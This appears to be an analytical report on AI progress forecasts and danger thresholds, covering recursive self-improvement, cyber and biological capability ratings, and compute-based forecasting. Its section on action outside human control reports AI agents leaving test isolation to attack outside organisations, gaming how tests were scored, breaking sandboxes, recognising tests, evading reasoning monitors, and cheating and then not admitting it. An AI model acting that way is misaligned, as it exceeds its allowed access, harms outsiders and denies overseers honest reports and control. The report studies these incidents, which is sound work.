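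### Recursive improvement as a way past the limits

Whitfill and colleagues assume no recursive improvement. In their main model, only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, so a million extra AI researchers would not speed it up. They say their forecast holds only until AI research starts to speed itself up without more compute, if it ever does.

The dispute is about whether research labour can replace experiments. If it can't, automated researchers will generate more ideas than anyone has the compute to test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several findings that support the view that it can't. About 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. One study found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small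 scale, which suggests that some improvements help only in larger training runs. Automated researchers also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Better researchers, however, waste fewer experiments. Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Its models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If models' judgement keeps improving, they could make more progress with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental compute to measure how well one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive.

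Cunningham and colleagues avoid settling this by asking how strong the whole feedback loop is. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This requires

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the first term they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. For the last they use 6.5, which means a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the index. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

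Cunningham and colleagues' best estimate of the actual figure is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when nobody had shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

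Even when feedback is below the threshold, AI's help speeds up progress. At 9%, each improvement leads to a further one about 0.6 times as large, then another about 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original. But progress still depends on growth in outside inputs, so a compute slowdown would slow it. Only feedback above the threshold would let AI progress overcome the limits on chips and electricity.

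Newer evidence points to stronger feedback. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on November 5, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains, is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

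The report doesn't show that the feedback has become self-sustaining. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model scores less than five points higher than Mythos 5, the reported gain grew by more than 15% per point. But people tend to overestimate such gains, and a twelvefold gain is hard to reconcile with progress that is only twice as fast. Either the staff are wrong about their productivity, or something other than labour, quite possibly compute for experiments, is holding research back.

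METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. However, Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check it. The acceleration also took place while Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, so it shows only that AI can speed up research when compute is growing fast. No one has tested whether AI could keep research going at that speed with compute growing 1.5-fold a year.

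An acceleration could also be temporary, or limited to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. When AI speeds up only one part of model development, the parts it doesn't speed up eventually limit the pace. AI research agents also do best where a computer can check the result quickly, so capability might improve sharply in programming and mathematics but continue at the old rate in work that depends on judgement. Over a longer period, Genewein and colleagues think recursive improvement could in principle produce faster-than-exponential growth until obstacles slow it at a point nobody can yet predict.

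If recursive improvement took hold, it could cancel most of the delay in the worked example. Todd thinks that millions of copies of a model able to do month-long tasks could greatly increase research productivity, and that the resulting feedback could produce three to five years of progress in less than one. In the seven-month case, month-long tasks arrive in mid-2031, and getting from there to year-long tasks would take about two years at the pace before the slowdown. A burst of the size Todd describes would produce that much progress in five to eight months, so year-long tasks would arrive around the beginning of 2032 instead of in 2038. In the four-month case, month-long tasks arrive in spring 2028, and the burst could begin while compute was still growing fourfold a year.

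## Choosing a danger threshold, and which ones have been reached

A year-long time horizon describes how much work AI can do, not the harm it can cause. Whether dangerous capability arrives before scaling slows depends on which danger is meant. For serious cyberattacks, it probably does, because OpenAI gave a model its highest rating for them in September 2026, well before compute growth is expected to slow. Nobody claims that AI has already reached another threshold, the ability to overpower humanity.

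### Five candidate thresholds

| Danger threshold | Closest level that a developer has defined | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with serious cyberattacks | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Reached, according to OpenAI |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic's CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (novel weapons) | Anthropic treats its models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2 |
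| Autonomous action outside human control | Google DeepMind's levels for undermining human control; Anthropic rates the overall risk instead | Agents have attacked outsiders without permission, but no public case shows one staying beyond control |
| Automation of AI research | OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement | High reached, according to OpenAI; full automation not reached |
| Ability to disempower humanity | None | Not reached |

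The thresholds differ in how much the AI has to do by itself. In most cases of the first two, a person wants to do harm and the AI supplies skill the person lacks. In the third, AI systems do something nobody authorised. Automating AI research isn't a harm in itself, but it could bring the other thresholds closer. Crossing the last threshold would mean people could no longer correct their mistakes.

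OpenAI defines its capability levels in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic defines its own in its Responsible Scaling Policy. When a model reaches a level, the company has to add safeguards before releasing it. The levels mostly describe what a model could do without those safeguards, so the public may not be able to use an ability that a developer reports.

### Cyberattack

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

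OpenAI's models went from the High to the Critical level of cyber capability in about seven months. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. It kept GPT-5.6 below Critical because, according to the system card, the models could find flaws and parts of attacks but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by themselves. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

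Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. It might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public only between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws. Security experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer, and in the operating system it gave an ordinary user account full control.

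Despite the rating, Astra can't break into everything. Irregular, a company that tests models on real software and hardware, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra, but neither model solved any in the top category. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, exploited recent browser flaws in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, but the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's tests stayed unsolved. GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model for everyday work, exploited the browser flaws in 50.5% of attempts, and OpenAI rates it Critical too.

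The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI agents attack them.

| AISI range | Difficulty | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | 32 steps, weak defences | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | the same | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
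| Zero Energy, December 2026 | strong defences, no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

Human professionals need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April, a model finished it for the first time. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a new version raised the success rate to 6 of 10, but this is weak evidence of improvement because chance alone would often produce a gap that large between two sets of ten runs. The new version also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had passed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

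The December result is much clearer. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The agents were given network access but no passwords, and had to take over the most protected part of the network, where the fictional company kept its research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

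That is close to OpenAI's second condition for Critical, and AISI tested it on a network that OpenAI did not design. However, the setup helped the models. AISI notes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had switched off their safeguards. No human defenders were watching, and one of Windows' stronger protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the agents more access at the start than AISI intended. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise" in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once they are inside a network, but little evidence of how they would get in.

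### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has separate levels for existing and new weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of its policy, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. To reach CB-2, which covers new weapons, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

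In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had thought ruled out CB-2 for that model. Opus 5.5 may still be close to the CB-2 threshold. In June, Anthropic had called the same decision much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

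Anthropic repeated the decision in November for Claude Mythos 5.2, after an exercise in which experts used the model on research problems. The problems concerned rare-earth metals and viruses that infect bacteria, presumably as safe substitutes for weapons work. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how novel its ideas were. The model saved experts a lot of time but didn't supply the judgement that the CB-2 definition requires.

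OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the model before release, found mixed changes and no distinct step up in capability. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio was more concerned that an early version rarely refused requests about evading safety screening once OpenAI had turned off the separate filters. OpenAI fixed this before launch.

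None of these tests show whether a novice with an AI model could do the laboratory work. The one randomised trial on that question gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks modelled on the production of a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 and the rest only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubles a novice's chance of success. It does make a very large effect unlikely for models of that generation. Nobody has published a similar trial with the models of 2026, which are much more capable.

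The evidence that AI has passed a danger threshold is weaker for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because written tests mostly measure knowledge, which is only part of what making a weapon requires. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". This suggests that people are seeking such help, but it doesn't show how much the models contributed.

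### Action outside human control

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes capability levels for this threshold, based on whether a model can reason and hide its actions well enough to undermine human control. Anthropic instead makes an overall judgement of risk, which also depends on how models tend to behave and how well people monitor them. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. It argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that severe misalignment (goals or habits that conflict with what the developer intended) throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent milder kinds from causing a catastrophe.

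This threshold has three parts: an agent can get out of the environment its operators meant to keep it in, it would try to do so without being told, and it could keep going after people tried to stop it. The incidents of 2026 showed the first two, at least for some models.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI did not realize that its agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

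Other organisations had similar failures. Anadolu Agency reported on July 31 that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured. AISI describes its own incident in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had given agents internet access to make a cybersecurity test realistic, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people.

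These cases meet the narrow version of the threshold, because AI agents have attacked outsiders on their own initiative. But there is no public evidence that any of them kept running after their operators stepped in. An AI system would have to do that to be beyond human control in the sense that worries most people, and it would need computers to run on, money to pay for them and a way to avoid detection for months.

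Tests of newer models look more reassuring. OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the share of scenarios in which the model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

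The developers may have trained the models to behave better, or the models may have become better at recognising tests. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic admits that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI saw more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better, in some tests, at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning, according to the system card that Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

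Asking models whether they have misbehaved doesn't help much. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it. Low rates of misbehaviour in recent tests are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI hasn't relied on those results alone. It paused the training of its most capable models for the second time in three months, then resumed in October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

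### Objections to the ratings

Developers define the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether their own models have reached them, and they can also change the definitions. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to refer to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It now refers to replacing world-leading specialists, which seems harder to meet. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Zvi complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have triggered CB-2. He also rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for speeding up AI research. That decision came days after METR estimated that AI had already nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress. METR's estimate concerned a somewhat more capable internal model, but the two models are close enough to make Anthropic's confidence hard to justify.

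Companies also make mistakes about their own safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. It downgraded a verdict it had published in February, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

This objection is weak for cyberattack, where AISI reached much the same conclusion as OpenAI using its own cyber range. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of the Critical rating, though this doesn't prove it was impartial, since a frightening rating can be good publicity for a company that sells security tools. The objection is much stronger for biology. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, found that it depended heavily on labour-intensive tests, which outsiders can't easily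 repeat. A company's own assessment of biological risk could overstate or understate the danger.

Some ratings are only precautions. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people acquire biological weapons, according to a summary of its *System card*. OpenAI's August 7 announcement about Astra was also a precaution. Counting every precaution as a threshold reached will date the thresholds too early.

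A rating's wording usually shows which kind it is. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it believes Astra meets the Critical threshold, and supported this with working attacks on real software. Anthropic writes that it treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which is a decision about safeguards and could be correct even if the model fell a little short of that threshold. So it is reasonable to count the cyber threshold as reached and the first biological one as possibly reached.

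A further objection is that success in a test range doesn't show that AI can cause the same harm in the real world. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review Zero Energy's design, made this point. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Safeguards on public models are another barrier. But Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees.

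Evidence also comes from outside the ranges. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used a specialised model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and that its developer, Mozilla, classified them all as high severity. Attackers have used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It isn't clear how much AI contributed to those attacks, and skilled people might have managed them without it. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence because no person directed it.

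The safeguards may also be only a temporary barrier. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's controls, are four to six months behind the best models. He expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. The best model may therefore reach a danger threshold some months before the corresponding harm is widely possible, which gives defenders that long to fix their systems.

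The last objection, that a severe cyberattack is a long way from human extinction, is correct. An attack on a bank or a ministry can cost billions and endanger lives, but organisations recover from it. To disempower humanity, AI systems would have to defeat many defenders at once and keep what they had gained while people fought back. Breaking into networks would help, but they would also need other abilities, such as long-term planning, deception and control of physical resources. Reaching the cyber threshold shows that scaling has produced one serious danger before any slowdown, but it isn't much evidence about when, or whether, AI will disempower humanity.

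### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have instead set thresholds for training compute, measured in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use 10²⁶. These thresholds don't estimate how much compute makes a model dangerous, so passing them doesn't settle whether dangerous capability arrives before scaling slows. On Nesov's figures, the largest training runs had passed the European threshold by 2022 and the American one by 2024, but the first Critical rating for cyberattack came only in 2026, and AI still hasn't reached the most serious capability thresholds.

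Compute thresholds are better understood as a way to select models for closer scrutiny, much as doctors use age to choose whom to screen for a disease. In Europe, developers must test models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risks, reduce any they find and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that a particular model above the threshold is safe enough to be exempt, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below it, so the threshold is not meant to mark the point at which danger begins.

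Compute is convenient for this purpose because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, while dangerous abilities show up only when somebody tests the finished model. But the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. If algorithmic progress makes each operation go three times further every year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would take

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

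in 2026, which is below both legal lines. Training compute also leaves out what happens afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra used about 73 million tokens in a typical attack on Zero Energy, and AISI thinks larger budgets or better tools could have improved the result without any further training.

A single compute threshold also cannot cover every kind of danger. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A specialised model could be worth checking for biological risk at a thousandth of the compute that would prompt a check on a general model.

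## Estimating the thresholds that have not been reached

Estimates of when AI will automate AI research, or outperform people at most cognitive work, run from about 2028 to 2050 and beyond. No system has either ability yet, so forecasters can't test for them directly. Instead, they choose a measure that they expect to track progress toward the ability, such as training compute, the length of tasks AI can do, or the revenue it earns. They guess the level at which AI would cross the threshold, then extrapolate the trend to estimate when AI will reach it. Critics mostly dispute the connection between the measure and the threshold.

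### Compute anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She had no such model to measure, so she used biology as a guide. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists six of these anchors. One is the computation a human brain performs from birth to the age of 32, another is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved, and a third starts from the size of the genome. Cotra gave most weight to the other three, which assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain, trained with the methods of 2020:

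training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second (the amount of experience a person has in one second). H is the effective horizon, or how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is how many horizons' worth of data a network of that size needs. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, since anything from one second to several years seemed plausible. Her median requirement ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on the horizon.

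Better algorithms reduce the compute required. Multiplying the compute of each later training run by the gain in efficiency since 2020 is an equivalent adjustment. The table does this for the largest runs that Nesov thought possible in 2026 and 2028 and that Epoch AI thought possible in 2030, first with the 30% annual gain that Cotra assumed and then with the threefold annual gain that researchers have estimated since.

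| Year | Largest training run (FLOP) | Worth with 2020 methods, at 1.3× a year | Worth with 2020 methods, at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 2028 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10³² |
| 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ |

If algorithms improve by 30% a year, even the largest training run of 2030 will fall short of 10³¹, the bottom of Cotra's range. If they improve threefold a year, developers will pass 10³¹ in about 2027 and cover three of the range's seven orders of magnitude by 2030. The other four would take more than twelve years if compute then grew 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion.

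Cotra's median date was in the 2050s, which now looks too late to most forecasters. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces the error to growth rates. Cotra projected that effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times. Over six years, that gap compounds to a factor of about 700. Roughly three quarters of the gap came from algorithmic progress, the input on which Cotra said she had spent the least time. She relied mainly on one paper about an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already made the easy gains. When John Crox put newer growth rates into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

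Alexander regards this as a near success for the method because 2030 is close to what other forecasters now expect, but agreement with other forecasts doesn't show that the method works. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the compute requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. That judgment is also premature, because nobody will know the requirement until somebody trains such a model.

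The weakest assumption in Cotra's estimates is that the human brain is evidence of how much compute it takes to train transformative AI. Her lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing to adulthood. Taken literally, that is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP, which developers passed by 2022 without producing transformative AI. Alexander thinks METR's results also rule out her estimates that assume a horizon of seconds, since AI can already do most tasks of that length. However, Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback in training, not how long a task takes a person, which is what METR measures. A model trained with quick feedback might still learn to do long tasks, so her low estimates remain possible.

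### Extrapolating coding ability

Other forecasters start from what AI can already do. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast when an automated coder will arrive, meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. They estimate the time horizon an automated coder would need, calculate the effective compute needed to reach it, and project when the leading company will have that much. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

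Kokotajlo and Lifland had both shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 respectively, after METR revised its tasks and new models stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. So roughly a third of the change in his forecast date came from his judgement of how long the horizon must be.

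If horizons keep doubling every four months, as in the earlier worked example, they will reach one year in mid-2029. Kokotajlo's date is a year earlier and depends on horizons growing faster than exponentially or on AI speeding up its own development.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project conceded that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one, the part AI contributes, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

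5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The endpoint matters little here. An uplift of 32, which the group's full model implies, adds less than four months. The starting point matters more, because nobody knows how much AI helps today. METR's study of programmers found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

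The estimated growth rate rests mostly on reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. That implies a doubling time of two months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly to correct for an unusually strong model and partly out of deference to researchers he respects. But the two surveys aren't directly comparable, since the first gives a median among heavy users and the second an average. Relying on such reports is also risky. The staff later claimed a twelvefold gain, which, taken at face value, would put an automated coder about four months away.

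The August update also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this agreement as a reason for more confidence, but it is a weak reason because the same people chose the inputs for each method and all three set the requirement within the same model. The group admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

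The forecasters' remaining disagreements are partly intuitive. In a comment, Lifland attributed the largest disagreement outside the model to a "vibes-level difference" over how quickly coding agents will improve. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. AI Futures Project had published no newer forecast by late November.

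The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts have moved both ways. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027, largely because it predicted less help from AI along the way. In January 2026, Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the change and quoted Kokotajlo as finding progress "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. By April, the median forecasts had moved about eighteen months earlier again. The scenario has held up better than these swings suggest. The group graded it in August and found that events were moving at 70–90% of its pace, although China had not consolidated its AI projects and the public was much less concerned about AI than the scenario predicted.

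Automating coding would not be enough to automate AI research, because researchers also decide which experiments are worth running. Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at making these choices, but only on tasks with answers that can be checked.

### Extrapolating revenue

One advantage of using revenue to measure AI capability is that customers pay for work they find useful, even if no one can score it. Todd estimates that frontier AI companies earn about $100 billion a year and that their revenue has more than tripled each year for over four years. Another hundredfold increase would bring revenue to $10 trillion around 2030. AI that earned that much would probably be close to doing most remote work.

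Todd calls the $10 trillion figure an order-of-magnitude guess. He considers $1 trillion too low and $100 trillion too high, since $100 trillion is nearly the output of the whole world. White-collar workers earn roughly a quarter of world output, but AI could do their work for much less, and companies would take years to adopt it fully. At the growth rate he assumes, a tenfold error in the target would move the date by two years in either direction. If revenue kept growing at the 5.5-fold rate he reports for 2026, it would reach $10 trillion in mid-2029.

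A more serious weakness is that the scaling window may close before revenue has grown 100-fold. At the growth rates in earlier sections, the world's AI compute would increase about 20-fold between late 2026 and late 2030, so revenue would have to grow five times as much as compute. The leading companies could perhaps supply a factor of two by doubling their share of the world's chips. The remaining factor of 2.5 would have to come from more valuable work or more efficient models. That is plausible while AI is improving quickly, but relying on it means assuming much of the progress that the extrapolation is supposed to predict.

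So far, people who extrapolated AI revenue have underestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They had started from an outdated revenue figure, but correcting it would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. The corrected forecast would still have been too low because many assumed revenue would double or triple each year, and it grew 4.8 times.

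### Whether reinforcement learning can keep paying off

Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that compute will produce less progress than these extrapolations assume, because reinforcement learning scales badly. OpenAI had published charts of how its early reasoning models improved on a mathematics competition with more training or more compute for answering. Raising the score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute for answering, but on Ord's reading it would take about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

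He then compared this with ordinary training on text. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute, and earlier research suggests that 1,000 times as much thinking brings a similar gain. Doubling the orders of magnitude again, from three to six, means that a step of that size would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

Developers could afford the early increases because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as training on text, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, as they seem to have been for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by

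(1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5.5

On the figures above, the largest training runs of 2030 will use about 50 times as much compute as those of 2026. If Ord is right and developers use the whole increase for reinforcement learning, they will get less than a third of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Using it for ordinary training would bring most of that improvement.

The estimate assumes that reinforcement learning stays as inefficient as it was in a few early models, and it relies on charts from which OpenAI had removed some of the numbers. Progress since then has been faster than the argument suggests. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, models had solved nearly all of its hardest tier. Better training tasks have helped, and training on text has not stalled, contrary to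 what Ord thought. The leading explanation for the strength of Anthropic's Mythos is a significantly larger training run on text.

Ord was probably right that longer thinking would matter more. OpenAI claims that its models solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous unsolved questions in mathematics, and says they wrote over 100 billion tokens to do it. Unlike training, thinking has to be paid for at every use. A developer or government might therefore have a dangerous ability for some time before others could afford it, so a forecast has to specify the price as well as the ability.

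### Reliability, messy work and what benchmarks measure

Critics doubt that success on METR's tasks implies AI could do a software engineer's job. Engineers work on projects that last months, depend on colleagues and have no clear test of success. METR's tasks are much tidier, and its best-known figure is based on a success rate of only 50%.

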